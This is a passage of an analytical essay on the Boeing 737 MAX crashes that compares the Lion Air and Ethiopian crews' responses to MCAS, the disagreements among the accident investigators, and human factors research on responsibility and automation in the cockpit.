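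Recognizing a runaway was harder still. The stabilizer paused between activations, and it stopped and reversed all 21 times in a row that the Lion Air captain pressed the trim switch. A pilot who expects a runaway to be continuous has little reason to suspect one when his switch works every time. Two of Boeing's assumptions therefore conflicted, because the better a crew trimmed, the less the fault resembled a runaway that called for the cutout switches.

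The Denpasar captain found that the switches remedied the problem, but he blamed a different function, the Speed Trim System (STS). In his report to the airline, he wrote "STS also running to the wrong direction".

It probably helped that he was not flying at the time. He could watch the stabilizer move after the first officer released the trim switch, while the first officer was occupied with the force on the control column. On Lion Air 610, the pilot who was not flying was busy with a checklist and the radio.

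### Would knowing about MCAS have changed the outcome?

KNKT believes that Boeing should have told pilots about MCAS, mainly because knowing about it would have shortened a crew's search for the right response and improved their chances. Without a description, a crew had to work out what was moving the nose and then find a procedure that fit, while every incomplete correction left the aircraft harder to hold. Even the Denpasar crew, who recovered without knowing about the system, needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds. The Ethiopian crew crashed even though the bulletin had given them some knowledge of the fault, but these two outcomes are not enough to show that knowledge doesn't improve a crew's chances.

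The Ethiopian flight offers some support for it. Its crew reached the cutout switches in about 35 seconds, roughly a sixth of the time the Denpasar crew took, and after two activations instead of 12. The bulletin may well be the reason, but the crew could also have acted quickly because the nose-down force was severe from the start and every 737 pilot learns the runaway procedure. As the BEA points out, the airline had distributed the bulletin only through an electronic document system, so it is uncertain how much of it the pilots had absorbed.

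The Ethiopian pilots' problem was more the order of their actions than the diagnosis. They needed to trim out the force before cutting power to the electric trim. The bulletin mentioned this in a note, as something pilots could do. The Ethiopian investigators argue that the note did not match the checklist's steps or the way pilots had practiced them, which was to go to the switches at once. When the airline asked Boeing for more guidance, Boeing's reply of 3 December 2018 also directed crews to the switches. The NTSB reads the same documents the opposite way, because the FAA's directive put electric trim before the switches. Both readings are possible, and the crew had no time to choose between them while a ground-proximity warning was sounding.

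Partial knowledge may have misled the captain. The bulletin described a failure that occurs "during manual flight only", and the Ethiopian investigators suggest he may have concluded that engaging the autopilot would stop the failure. That would explain his three attempts to do so, but this is speculation, since pilots also learn to use the autopilot to reduce their workload. The inference would have been reasonable for MCAS, which did not act while the autopilot was engaged, but not for the false reading, which also affected the autopilot. The investigators also criticize the FAA's directive for not mentioning the flaps, which a crew could have left extended to avoid MCAS altogether.

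Other differences between the flights make it impossible to isolate the effect of knowledge:

- **Crew.** The Denpasar crew had a third pilot to watch the flight path and check their work. The Ethiopian first officer had 361 hours of flying experience in total, and the BEA thinks the events overwhelmed him from the moment the stick shaker started.
- **Instruments.** At Denpasar, the pilot flying had correct displays. On both accident flights, the captain flew with the faulty ones, until the last minute of Lion Air 610.
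- **Speed and height.** The Denpasar crew used the cutout switches at about 10,000 feet. The Ethiopian crew used them close to the ground, at nearly maximum operating speed and with takeoff thrust set.
- **Warnings.** The 59-degree error on Ethiopian 302 produced a false minimum speed high enough to mislead the autopilot, and ground-proximity warnings followed when the aircraft descended.
- **Workload.** The Denpasar captain declared an urgent situation, and the controller let him fly straight ahead. The Lion Air 610 crew declared nothing and had to keep turning.

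The Denpasar captain had also heard about the aircraft's new sensor, which KNKT thinks helped him identify the problem. The next crew apparently did not know about it. After landing, he logged the disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes and a warning light, but not the stick shaker, the runaway trim or his use of the cutout switches, which he had returned to normal. The voice recording from Lion Air 610 contains no discussion of the previous flight's faults. A full log entry might have helped that crew as much as a page about MCAS in the manual, and might have kept the aircraft on the ground.

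The argument that knowing about MCAS would have helped is strongest for Lion Air 610. Its captain kept the aircraft under control for more than eight minutes after the first activation, and the stabilizer was close to a trimmed position after most of his corrections. Had he known that MCAS was moving it, he could have set the cutout switches at almost any point in that time, and the manual trim wheel would probably still have turned. He could also have extended the flaps again, or at least warned the first officer to keep trimming. The Ethiopian pilots had about half a minute, and they needed to know to hold the trim switch several times longer than usual before cutting power to the trim motor.

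## How investigators judged the pilots and the assumptions

Investigators from four countries used the recordings to explain the crashes and agreed that MCAS was central to both. The Indonesian, American and Ethiopian agencies found that Boeing had misjudged how pilots would respond. The investigators disagreed mainly about the crew of Ethiopian 302. Ethiopia's investigators named MCAS alone as the probable cause, while the American NTSB and the French BEA wanted the report to name the crew's actions as well.

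### What an accident report is for

Countries investigate airliner crashes under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, a treaty that nearly every country has joined. Under the annex, an investigation's only objective is to prevent further accidents, and investigators are not to apportion blame or liability. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB) quotes this rule at the front of its final report, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). Indonesia's KNKT warns that its reports "may be misleading if used for any other purpose".

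An investigator can call an action a cause of a crash without calling it a fault. If a pilot trims for one second when the aircraft needs ten, the short press helps explain the crash, even if it was understandable. Readers usually confuse cause with fault, especially while courts and newspapers are deciding whom to blame.

Agencies also present causes differently. US law requires the NTSB to determine a probable cause, which it usually states in a sentence or two before any contributing factors. Such a short statement makes the main conclusion easy to find, but it leaves out most of the story, and anyone it mentions looks like the culprit.

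KNKT listed contributing factors for the Lion Air 610 accident instead of giving a probable cause. Contributing factors are actions, omissions and conditions without which the accident would have been less likely or less severe. KNKT listed them in chronological order and did not rank them, so the list starts with Boeing's assumptions about pilots, made years before the flight, and ends with the accident crew. Readers therefore can't tell from the list how much KNKT thought each factor mattered.

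### KNKT on Lion Air 610

KNKT found nine main contributing factors, according to AIN's *Lion Air Crash Report Cites Failures Boeing FAA and Crew* (2019). Five concern the design of MCAS and what Boeing told pilots: the wrong assumptions, the decision based on them to accept a single sensor, the resulting vulnerability, the lack of guidance on MCAS, and the missing AOA DISAGREE alert. Two concern the angle-of-attack sensor, which a repair shop had miscalibrated and mechanics then installed without catching the error. Another is the Denpasar captain's incomplete log entry, and the remaining one concerns the crew of the flight that crashed.

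KNKT wrote that Boeing's assumptions about pilots, "even though consistent with current industry guidelines, turned out to be incorrect". This criticism applies to the guidelines as much as to Boeing, since other aircraft designed under them might be based on the same mistaken assumptions.

The maintenance findings suggest that responsibility for the Lion Air crash extended beyond Boeing and the pilots. KNKT could not establish that mechanics had properly tested the replacement sensor after installing it. A proper test would probably have revealed the sensor's 21-degree error and kept the aircraft from flying with it. Better maintenance could therefore have prevented the crash, but it would not have made MCAS safe, because a sensor can also fail in the air, as one did on Ethiopian 302.

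KNKT criticized the pilots for not effectively managing the alerts, the repeated MCAS activations and the distracting calls from air traffic control. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes KNKT as attributing this to "the difficulty of the situation" and to weaknesses in flying by hand, carrying out checklists and communicating. The same weaknesses had appeared in training. In 2013, for example, an assessor rated the first officer's simulator check unsatisfactory for "a lack of situational awareness and judgment", and he had problems in later checks too.

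These records count against Lion Air as well as the first officer, because the airline knew of his weaknesses and kept him flying. They also matter for Boeing's assumptions, because a manufacturer that sells hundreds of aircraft around the world has to expect that some pilots will have records like his.

### The NTSB on multiple alerts

The main conclusion of the NTSB's 2019 report was that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of multiple alerts on pilots' responses. The NTSB did not try to determine the cause of either crash. It was working from preliminary information and wanted to change the certification process quickly because manufacturers were still using it.

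The failed vane triggered MCAS and also set off several warnings, each with its own procedure. The NTSB cites research in which competing alerts overloaded pilots and narrowed their attention, so that they responded late or dealt with the wrong problem first. Boeing had tested and analyzed only the stabilizer movement, so its "major" rating depended on how pilots responded to a much simpler problem than the one the three crews faced.

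Boeing and the FAA had reason to anticipate that simultaneous alerts could confuse pilots. A US regulation, 14 CFR 25.1322, requires alerts to help a crew identify a problem and decide what to do, including when several alerts occur together. In 1996, an FAA team had warned that the secondary warnings from a major failure could make the primary one hard to find.

The NTSB also compared the crashes with the loss of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed probes became blocked. The BEA had concluded that the series of failure messages did not help the crew diagnose the problem quickly or connect it with the right procedure. The comparison suggests that multiple alerts can also confuse crews at other airlines and on other manufacturers' aircraft.

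The alerts' contribution to these two crashes is harder to determine. The NTSB showed that Boeing had ignored the alerts and that the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed, but it had no comparison flight with the same stabilizer movement and no alerts. The Lion Air captain countered 21 MCAS activations in a row with the stick shaker running, so the alerts did not stop him from trimming, but they may well have kept him from working out why he had to.

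The NTSB also relied on the broader principle that designers should limit the consequences of human error. A 2002 study by the FAA and the industry had called for aircraft that tolerate an incorrect response to a malfunction. By that standard, Boeing erred by leaving so little room for a wrong response, even if most crews would have responded correctly.

### The EAIB names MCAS alone

The EAIB published its final report on 23 December 2022, almost four years after the crash. The report's conclusions, reproduced by AeroInside, list the probable cause as "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs from the MCAS", triggered by the false angle-of-attack reading, together with what the bureau called its "unrecoverable activation system".

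All ten contributing factors concern MCAS, Boeing's safety assessment, or the alerts, training and information that Boeing provided. They include the reliance on one sensor, the failure to evaluate the combined effect of the alerts, and Boeing's failure to answer Ethiopian Airlines' questions after the Lion Air crash. None faults the crew, the airline or the Ethiopian regulator.

Much of this agrees with KNKT and the NTSB, but the EAIB report also contradicts itself. The EAIB listed Boeing's failure to consider an uncommanded MCAS activation as one contributing factor, then accepted in the next that Boeing had considered it. In its analysis, the EAIB wrote that MCAS and the lack of training "did not trigger these accidents", and blamed production defects that made the sensors fail. It blamed such defects for the Lion Air 610 accident too, although KNKT had traced that aircraft's sensor error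 to a bad repair.

The EAIB based its theory on electrical and flight control faults that the Ethiopian aircraft had shown since December 2018. It argued correctly that a bird strike could not explain those faults, but they need not have had the same cause as the vane's failure. Collins Aerospace, which made the sensor, found that the recorded data did not fit any internal failure and closely matched earlier cases in which a bird had broken off part of a vane.

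The EAIB also gave weight to the lack of bird remains near the runway. According to NTSB comments quoted by AeroInside, the search took place eight days after the crash and did not cover the area the aircraft was crossing when the reading jumped. Collins had an interest in clearing its product, but a bird strike still seems a much better explanation. The cause makes little difference to judging the pilots, because they faced the same false reading either way.

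### The American and French dissents

Under Annex 13, countries that take part in an investigation can comment on the draft report. If the investigating authority rejects their comments, the countries can ask for them to be appended to the final version. The BEA and the NTSB had been commenting on Ethiopian drafts since 2021, and both made this request.

The EAIB instead linked to documents that the two agencies considered out of date. The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its own comments on 27 December, and the BEA followed on 3 January. KNKT had handled a similar disagreement more openly by printing Lion Air's comments as an appendix to its report.

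The NTSB agreed that uncommanded MCAS inputs belonged in the probable cause, but it wanted the EAIB to add "the flight crew's inadequate use of manual electric trim and management of thrust". It also wanted the airline's failure to prepare its crews and the object that had struck the vane listed as contributing factors.

In *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, the BEA was more concerned with the first part of the flight, about 75 seconds, before MCAS first acted. When the stick shaker started, the crew should have followed the memorized stall recovery procedure, which begins with holding the column firmly, disengaging the autopilot and autothrottle, and lowering the nose. The captain lowered the nose but left the autothrottle on and tried to engage the autopilot.

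Five seconds after the stick shaker started, a message should have warned the crew that the two airspeed readings disagreed. The checklist for unreliable airspeed called for turning off the autopilot and autothrottle, raising the nose to 10 degrees and setting the engine fans to 80 percent, but the fans stayed at about 94 percent. Reducing thrust then would have kept the aircraft slower and probably made the column easier to hold, although MCAS would still have acted once the flaps were up.

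The BEA thought the captain's first attempts to engage the autopilot, one of them below the airline's 500-foot minimum, might be signs of rapidly growing stress. It also criticized the EAIB for not examining how training, experience and the airline's organization had influenced the pilots' behavior. Both agencies argued that investigators needed to list every causal factor to learn all the safety lessons, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*.

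Both the Ethiopian and American investigators had ties to interested parties. The EAIB answers to Ethiopia's transport ministry, and state-owned Ethiopian Airlines was one of its technical advisers. Boeing and Collins advised the American team. The French BEA had no obvious reason to protect Boeing, whose main rival, Airbus, is based in France, so its agreement with the NTSB makes their criticism of the crew more credible.

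The dispute continued after the EAIB published its report. In January 2023 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said in an interview that the Ethiopian report contained errors, according to The Jakarta Post's *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report* (2023). The NTSB (2023) also published further comments. Among other objections, it said that citing missing MCAS documentation was misleading because Boeing had sent airlines information after the Lion Air crash.

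### Whether the crew followed the procedures

In April 2019, Ethiopia's transport minister, Dagmawit Moges, said the pilots had followed all of Boeing's safety procedures, according to HeraldLIVE's *Investigators confirm Boeing 737 Max’s automated commands pushed nose down* (2019). The preliminary report contradicted her. AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance* noted that the crew had restored power to the trim motor after cutting it off. The FAA's directive told pilots to leave the switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight.

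She was right about one important step, the use of the cutout switches. The table compares what the procedures required with what the crew did.

| Required action | Procedure | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the autopilot off | Stall recovery, unreliable airspeed, runaway stabilizer | Tried four times to engage it, and flew with it on for 33 seconds after the third attempt |
| Turn off the autothrottle | The same three | Left it on |
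| Set moderate thrust | Unreliable airspeed | Left takeoff thrust set |
| Use the cutout switches | Runaway stabilizer | Used them about 35 seconds after MCAS first acted |
| Trim by hand | Runaway stabilizer | Tried, but could not turn the wheel |
| Leave the power off | FAA directive | Restored it after about two and a half minutes |

The strongest point for the NTSB and the BEA is that the crew left the autothrottle on. Turning it off was a step in all three procedures, so the crew did not have to identify the fault correctly to know to do it. A pilot would still have had to move the levers to change the thrust after turning it off.

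In its analysis, quoted by AeroInside, the EAIB gives reasons for several of these departures. Boeing's training manual called for stall exercises to begin with the autopilot on and the autothrottle off, so pilots practiced disengaging only the autopilot. The manual had no stall exercise for the moments after takeoff. It also recommended using automatic systems as much as possible in an abnormal situation, which may be why the captain wanted the autopilot.

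The EAIB also has a good explanation for why the crew did not reduce thrust. The captain's display and the stick shaker both indicated that the aircraft was dangerously slow, while the numerical speed reading kept rising. A pilot who believes he is close to a stall will hesitate to reduce power. The overspeed warning later sounded alongside the stick shaker for more than two minutes, so the crew had simultaneous warnings that they were too slow and too fast. The explanation is weaker for those last minutes, because both pilots called out the speed and the first officer's display was correct.

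It is uncertain whether the pilots saw the messages about disagreeing airspeed and altitude, because the flight recorder did not store them. The EAIB stated in a draft that the messages never appeared. The NTSB replied that all the conditions for displaying them had been met, and that simulations had confirmed when they would have come on. In the final version, the EAIB accepted that the messages might have appeared while the pilots were looking at a different warning light.

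The BEA thinks the messages appeared but the crew most probably never saw them. If so, the pilots didn't start a checklist they should have started because an alert failed to get their attention among several others. In 2019, the NTSB had accused Boeing of ignoring this problem.

The stall and airspeed procedures also conflicted. The stall procedure starts by lowering the nose, while the airspeed procedure holds it at 10 degrees above the horizon. To choose between them, the captain had to decide seconds after takeoff whether the stall warning was genuine. He lowered the nose from 15 degrees to 7 or 8, and the EAIB thinks he stopped there because he realized the warning was false. The BEA is right that he should then have turned to the airspeed checklist, but he had to work that out for himself.

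### Whether the aircraft was recoverable

The NTSB objected to the word "unrecoverable". FlightGlobal reported its view that "appropriate crew management of the event" under existing procedures would have allowed the pilots to recover. The EAIB replied in its analysis that the forces had become more than the pilots could manage. Each agency has good evidence for a different part of the flight. SKYbrary describes opposing MCAS as increasingly difficult and eventually impossible, which fits the recordings better than a single yes or no on whether the pilots could have recovered.

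The aircraft was recoverable until the crew used the cutout switches. A pilot could have held the electric trim switch until the column force was gone, which crews in the later simulator sessions found natural, and then cut power to the electric trim.

The EAIB questioned whether the captain could have trimmed further. Each of his inputs ended with the stabilizer at about 2.3 units, "for some unknown reason", and the bureau wrote that MCAS "denies trim authority". If the electric trim had stopped working at that position, the NTSB's criticism of him would be unfounded. Boeing examined possible failures of the trim system and found none that fit the data. The company had an interest in that finding, but the captain's 9-second input had just moved the stabilizer by 1.9 units, so the motor was working.

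A simpler explanation is that the captain may have taken the end of the ground-proximity warnings as a sign that he had trimmed enough. The EAIB records that he released the switch after the warnings stopped. He was still pulling with 80 pounds of force.

The EAIB has the better case about the period after the switches were off. According to FlightGlobal, investigators described the column forces in simulations of the flight as "unbearable for the duration held". They also tried to land with the same mistrim and the trim motor off, and failed. The NTSB could answer that slowing down would have helped. The Ethiopian interim report supports this. According to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*, the trim wheel became harder to turn as speed and mistrim increased. But the EAIB played down the effect of speed in its final report.

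The interim report does not show that slowing down would have been enough. At 2.5 degrees of mistrim or more, investigators could not move the trim wheel above 220 knots, and the accident aircraft was flying at 340 knots when the first officer tried it. The crew would have had to slow by more than 100 knots while both pilots were needed on the control columns.

When the pilots restored the power, they briefly had another way to recover. They could have corrected the mistrim with a long press on the electric trim switch and then cut the power again. The captain made only two brief presses. By then he had been pulling back on the control column with about 100 pounds of force for most of two and a half minutes, and few exhausted pilots would have found this solution.

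### Whether the NTSB's two positions fit together

In 2019 the NTSB criticized Boeing for assuming that pilots would respond correctly. Three years later it wanted the Ethiopian crew's failure to do so listed as a cause. These positions are compatible, because it can be unsafe for designers to assume a response that airlines should still expect of their crews.

Designers have to consider how often crews will fail across a whole fleet, including the tired, inexperienced and distracted ones, while investigators ask what would have saved a particular flight. If 19 out of 20 crews would trim fully and reduce thrust, an investigator would want to know why the twentieth did not. But if sensors failed once in a million flight hours, the safety limits allowed only 1 crew in 1,000 to fail, so a failure rate of 1 in 20 would be 50 times too high.

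After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that 99 out of 100 crews would react in time. Even that estimate implies a failure rate ten times too high. Aircraft therefore need safeguards against late reactions, even if designers expect crews to react in time. If a crew reacts too late and the aircraft has no safeguard, both help explain the crash.

The NTSB's positions on what help the pilots had are harder to reconcile. In 2019 it wrote that the crews of both accident flights "lacked tools to identify the most effective response". In its comments to the EAIB, it argued that checklists are designed to let crews diagnose and respond to a problem from what they can observe in the cockpit. Both statements can be true, because a crew can have the right checklist on board but no good way to choose it in time. But in that case the crew's "inadequate" trimming resulted partly from the design problem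 the NTSB itself had identified.

The expectation was also demanding because of how pilots had learned about the failure. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* notes that after the Lion Air crash, regulators ordered airlines to give pilots specific instructions but did not require formal training.

The NTSB was therefore justified in wanting the crew's actions in the report, but its proposed wording was lopsided. The agency called the crew's performance inadequate and the airline's preparation a failure, but described Boeing's part only as "uncommanded" inputs from a machine. KNKT's statement on the Lion Air crew is fairer because it describes both the pilots' weaknesses and the difficulty of the situation. The EAIB could have used similar wording, and it had already acknowledged in its analysis that engaging the autopilot and restoring the trim power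 went against the procedures.

### Hindsight, and one successful recovery

People who know how something ended tend to think the ending was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975 by giving people an account of a historical conflict and telling some of them how it had supposedly ended. Those people judged that ending more likely than people who had not been told.

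Hindsight bias is a particular danger in judging pilots from flight data. On a chart of Ethiopian 302, the stabilizer position is a single line that steps downward, and the reader already knows that this line matters. Instead of that chart, the captain had a shaking control column, two sets of instruments that disagreed, a "don't sink" voice warning and a trim wheel that also turns on normal flights.

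Comparing similar decisions that ended differently can help check for hindsight bias. The Denpasar captain also restored power to a runaway trim motor, and he flew on for more than an hour with the stick shaker going. If that aircraft had crashed, investigators would probably have made both decisions a major part of their explanation. The comparison is inexact because his aircraft was higher and much closer to trim, but it still suggests that the outcome influences which departures from procedure people notice.

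Boeing's engineers also deserve to be judged without hindsight. Relying on a single sensor looks like an obvious mistake after two crashes, but it did not look that way to everyone who approved it. However, the engineers had years to consider the design, while the Ethiopian crew had about six minutes in the air. Some engineers had also asked in emails about a faulty sensor and about a pilot ending up in a large mistrim. Those emails are evidence of what people could foresee before the crashes, so criticism based on them does not depend on hindsight.

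The Denpasar flight is also the main evidence that a crew could recover without knowing about MCAS. But one success in three flights is far too little evidence for Boeing to rely on recovery in a safety assessment, which required knowing that nearly every crew would manage it, in daylight or at night, with or without a third pilot in the cockpit.

### The argument about airmanship

William Langewiesche, a journalist and former professional pilot, made the best-known public case against the crews in the *New York Times Magazine* in September 2019. In *What Really Brought Down the Boeing 737 Max?* he accepted that MCAS was badly designed but argued that a false activation was a form of runaway trim, which a competent crew could stop with two switches. He blamed the crashes mainly on poor airmanship, meaning that the pilots lacked the judgment and handling skill needed when routines stop working.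 He thought the rapid growth of cheap air travel had left some airlines with pilots who could follow procedures but had little feel for flying.

Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 after birds disabled its engines, replied in a letter to the magazine. He agreed that inexperience and poor training were problems worldwide, but said they did not excuse the design of MCAS. He had flown both accident scenarios in a simulator, and wrote that the failure at first looked like a problem with airspeed and altitude rather than a runaway stabilizer. He had told Congress in June that even knowing what was coming, he could see how a crew might run out of time and altitude.

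Dan Carey, president of the American Airlines pilots' union, testified at the same hearing, three months before Langewiesche's article. People were already claiming that U.S. crews would have saved the aircraft. Carey rejected that claim and criticized Boeing for not telling pilots about MCAS. As a union president, he could be expected to defend pilots, but his members had also flown the MAX without knowing about the system.

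The crews' experience gives only partial support to Langewiesche. The figures below come from KNKT and the EAIB.

| Pilot | Total flying hours | Hours on the 737 |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610 captain | 6,028 | 5,176 |
| Lion Air 610 first officer | 5,174 | 4,286 |
| Ethiopian 302 captain | 8,122 | 4,017 on the previous generation, 103 on the MAX |
| Ethiopian 302 first officer | 361 | 207 |

Three of the four pilots had thousands of hours on the 737. The exception was the Ethiopian first officer, who had qualified for that role only five weeks before the crash and had 300 total hours, according to the BEA. He could not have held the job at a US airline, which generally requires 1,500 hours. Yet he was the one who suggested the cutout switches by name. The Lion Air first officer had nearly as many hours as his captain but handled the trim far worse.

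Hours are a crude measure of airmanship, and Langewiesche's argument was more about the quality of experience than the amount. The first officer's training record in KNKT's report, published five weeks after his article, supports him, as do the American and French criticisms of how the Ethiopian crew managed thrust. His argument is weaker where he describes the failure as an ordinary runaway, because it paused, stopped whenever a pilot trimmed, and came with warnings that pointed to other problems. Sullenberger's account fits the recordings better. He knew what to expect in the simulator, but surprise would only have made the problem harder.

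Nobody in the debate could cite a test in which American crews faced this failure unprepared, so the claim that they would have coped remains a guess. Langewiesche's account of declining skill also strengthens the case against Boeing. The company sold the MAX to airlines worldwide, and US rules required that pilots be able to counter a failure of such a system without exceptional skill. If many MAX pilots lacked the airmanship to deal with MCAS, Boeing should not have relied on that skill.

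## What human factors theory says about responsibility without authority

The argument over airmanship was about whether the pilots should have been able to stop MCAS. Since at least the early 1980s, human factors researchers had studied the more general problem of what happens when a machine controls part of a task and a person remains responsible for the result. They concluded that the person also needs the knowledge, time and means to change what the machine does. The MAX pilots had responsibility and override controls, so the theory is most useful here for judging how much those controls could help them.

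### Responsible but unable to act

David Woods, then a researcher at Westinghouse, described the problem of responsibility without authority in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), while writing about computer programs that advise experts. He imagined a program that asks its user for data, works out a solution and leaves the user to accept or reject it.

1. The user remains responsible for the outcome and can, in principle, overrule the program.
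2. The program has done the reasoning by itself, so the user has little basis for judging the solution.
3. Overruling the program may be very costly if it turns out to have been right.
4. Users may therefore stop overruling it altogether, which abandons their responsibility, or find reasons to reject everything it produces.

Woods called responsibility without authority a responsibility/authority double bind. He noted that people generally avoid it when they refer a problem to a human specialist, because they hand over the decision and the responsibility together. He also quoted a complaint that software for designing integrated circuits takes over the whole job, then leaves five wires unconnected for the engineer to fix. The engineer doesn't know why the software put anything where it did and has to rethink the problem from the beginning.

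*Behind Human Error* (Woods et al., 1994) extended the idea to people who work under strict procedures. In one example, after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, managers at a nuclear power plant required workers to follow every written procedure exactly. The procedures had gaps and sometimes contradicted each other. Workers who departed from a bad procedure broke the rule, but if they followed it, they were responsible for the bad result. They coped by quietly adapting the procedures, and one described this as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

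The book lists three ways a person advised by a machine can look wrong afterwards. The person can ignore the machine when it is right, follow it when it is wrong, or correctly distrust it and then fail to solve the problem alone. The book describes the research on splitting responsibility from authority as limited but consistent in finding that the split makes people worse at handling surprises that no routine covers.

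The 1985 argument fits the pilots only loosely, because MCAS gave them no advice to accept or reject. The later version fits Ethiopian 302 much better. Much like the engineer with the five wires, the crew correctly distrusted the stabilizer and cut its power, but then could not correct the mistrim that MCAS had left behind. The FAA's instruction to leave the power off also put them in a bind. If they had obeyed it and crashed anyway, critics could have asked why they never tried the electric motor. The bind was not complete, because a long press on the trim switch could still have saved them.

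### The tasks that automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described a designer who thinks people are unreliable and tries to replace them. Designers make errors too, and they cannot automate everything. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that may come with little support. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

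The operator's main remaining jobs are to watch the machine and to take over when it fails. Bainbridge gave several reasons why automation makes both harder:

- Manual skills fade when people don't use them, particularly the fine judgment of how much to do and when.
- People recall knowledge well only if they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by controlling it. Classroom instruction alone does not stick.
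- It takes time to build up a picture of what a process is doing. Some plant operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to act at once must do so with very little information.
- Nobody can keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour, so an alarm has to do it. Someone must then notice if the alarm fails.

Operators also tend to take over when something unusual is wrong. They then need more skill and a lighter workload than normal, but are likely to have the opposite.

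Much of this does not apply to MCAS. The pilots were flying by hand when it acted, so they had not lost concentration while watching a machine. The Lion Air first officer flew poorly by hand, but instructors had noted his weaknesses in training, so he may never have had the skill that automation could have eroded.

Bainbridge's point about the time needed to build up a picture applies here to a handover between two people. The first officer took control of Lion Air 610 six seconds after the captain asked him to, and the captain did not mention the trim. Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until it is out of control. On this flight it was the captain who compensated, by repeatedly returning the stabilizer to a safe position, and this probably hid the severity of the fault from the first officer before he took over.

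Her remedies depended on how fast a failure develops. For failures that take only a few seconds, she thought designers needed to provide a reliable automatic response. If they couldn't, and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the system. For slower failures, operators might "buy time" with responses they had practiced until they could perform them without thinking. That required frequent practice in a realistic simulator, and designers who understood the possible failures well enough to cover every type.

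A false MCAS activation was one of the slower failures, since each full movement took about nine seconds and the next came only after a pause. The memorized runaway stabilizer procedure was the kind of practiced response Bainbridge had in mind, so it was not unusual for Boeing to rely on it. But Boeing met neither of her conditions. Pilots moving to the MAX were not required to practice in a simulator, and Boeing had not checked whether crews would recognize this failure as a runaway stabilizer amid all the warnings that came with it.

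She was also skeptical of written procedures. No set of procedures covers every event, so operators have to fill the gaps, and she found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) concludes from her paper that unskilled people cannot supervise automation, because they would not know what they were looking at or looking for. Most of the MAX pilots were skilled, but before the Lion Air crash they had not been told about MCAS, so they could not supervise it either.

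### What a pilot in command has to know

*Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) is the most systematic attempt to turn these concerns into design rules for aircraft. Charles Billings, who worked at NASA, set out principles that build on one another. US regulations make the pilot in command responsible for the safety of the flight and give that pilot almost unlimited authority to secure it. To command in practice, the pilot must be actively involved in the operation, which requires information about how it is going. Because automatic systems can fail, this information must include what they are doing. The pilot can recognize a failure only by knowing how the system normally behaves, so its behavior must be predictable. Billings added that automated systems should also monitor pilots, that pilots must know what the automation is set to achieve, and that the automation must have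 information about what the pilots intend.

Billings's chain of principles starts with the pilot's responsibility and ends with the pilot's knowledge of the machine. If a designer withholds that knowledge, the pilot can no longer monitor the system, and the pilot's command becomes partly nominal. Billings based the principles on accidents, incident reports and field studies, so they reflect experienced judgment rather than measured results. He also warned that too much information could be as dangerous as too little, which gives some support to Boeing's wish to keep the manual short, but he considered information about the automation essential.

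Several of Billings's guidelines come close to describing what went wrong on the MAX. Automation that controls the aircraft should have limited authority and should not be able to "become insubordinate". It should not be able to make a difficult situation worse, or to fly the aircraft into the ground unless the pilot has explicitly told it to, and possibly not even then. Designers should assume that pilots will be tired, distracted and of below-average ability, because those pilots need the most help. Billings thanked two Boeing employees, among others, for reviewing his drafts. That was two decades before Boeing designed MCAS, so it is poor evidence of what the MAX's engineers had read, but at least some people at the company had encountered these ideas.

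Billings also wrote that such automation should never "fail silently". The trim wheels turned whenever MCAS moved the stabilizer, so MCAS is a less clear example of silent failure than it may seem. The autothrottle on Ethiopian 302 is a better example, because it left takeoff thrust set without any warning.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew on simulator studies, surveys and incident reports to explain how crews lose track of automation. In their account, an automation surprise starts with a mismatch between what the crew thinks a system is doing and what it is doing. The mismatch can arise from a wrong input or from the system changing its behavior in response to its sensors. Crews generally do not notice it on their displays but discover it when the aircraft does something unexpected, and by then they may have too little time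 to recover.

Woods and Sarter found that surprises were most likely when three conditions occurred together: the system acts without an immediately preceding command, its users have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. MCAS fully met the first condition. Before the Lion Air crash, it also fully met the second, because pilots had no understanding of it. It partly met the third, since pilots could see the trim wheel move but had no indication of why it was moving or when it would move again.

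The two researchers also collected replies they heard from designers after such breakdowns, including that the system had "performed as designed". In a narrow sense MCAS did, because its software responded correctly to the sensor reading it received. That defense works only if "the system" means just the software, not the vane that supplied the reading or the pilots who had to correct it. Boeing's safety assessment, however, had included the pilots.

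### Could a pilot notice, identify and stop it in time?

Pilots quickly noticed the effects of MCAS. They were reacting to the aircraft's behavior and not to an indicator, as Woods and Sarter would have expected.

Identifying the cause was much harder. *Behind Human Error* describes "garden-path" problems, in which strong early clues point to a plausible but wrong answer and weaker clues to the right answer come later. On the MAX, the stick shaker and disagreeing instruments were the strong early clues, and the stabilizer's stop-start movement was the weaker, later one. According to the book, a team usually needs someone with a fresh view to help it abandon a mistaken diagnosis. The Denpasar flight fits this theory because it had a third pilot in the cockpit and a captain who was not busy flying, although a single flight is weak evidence.

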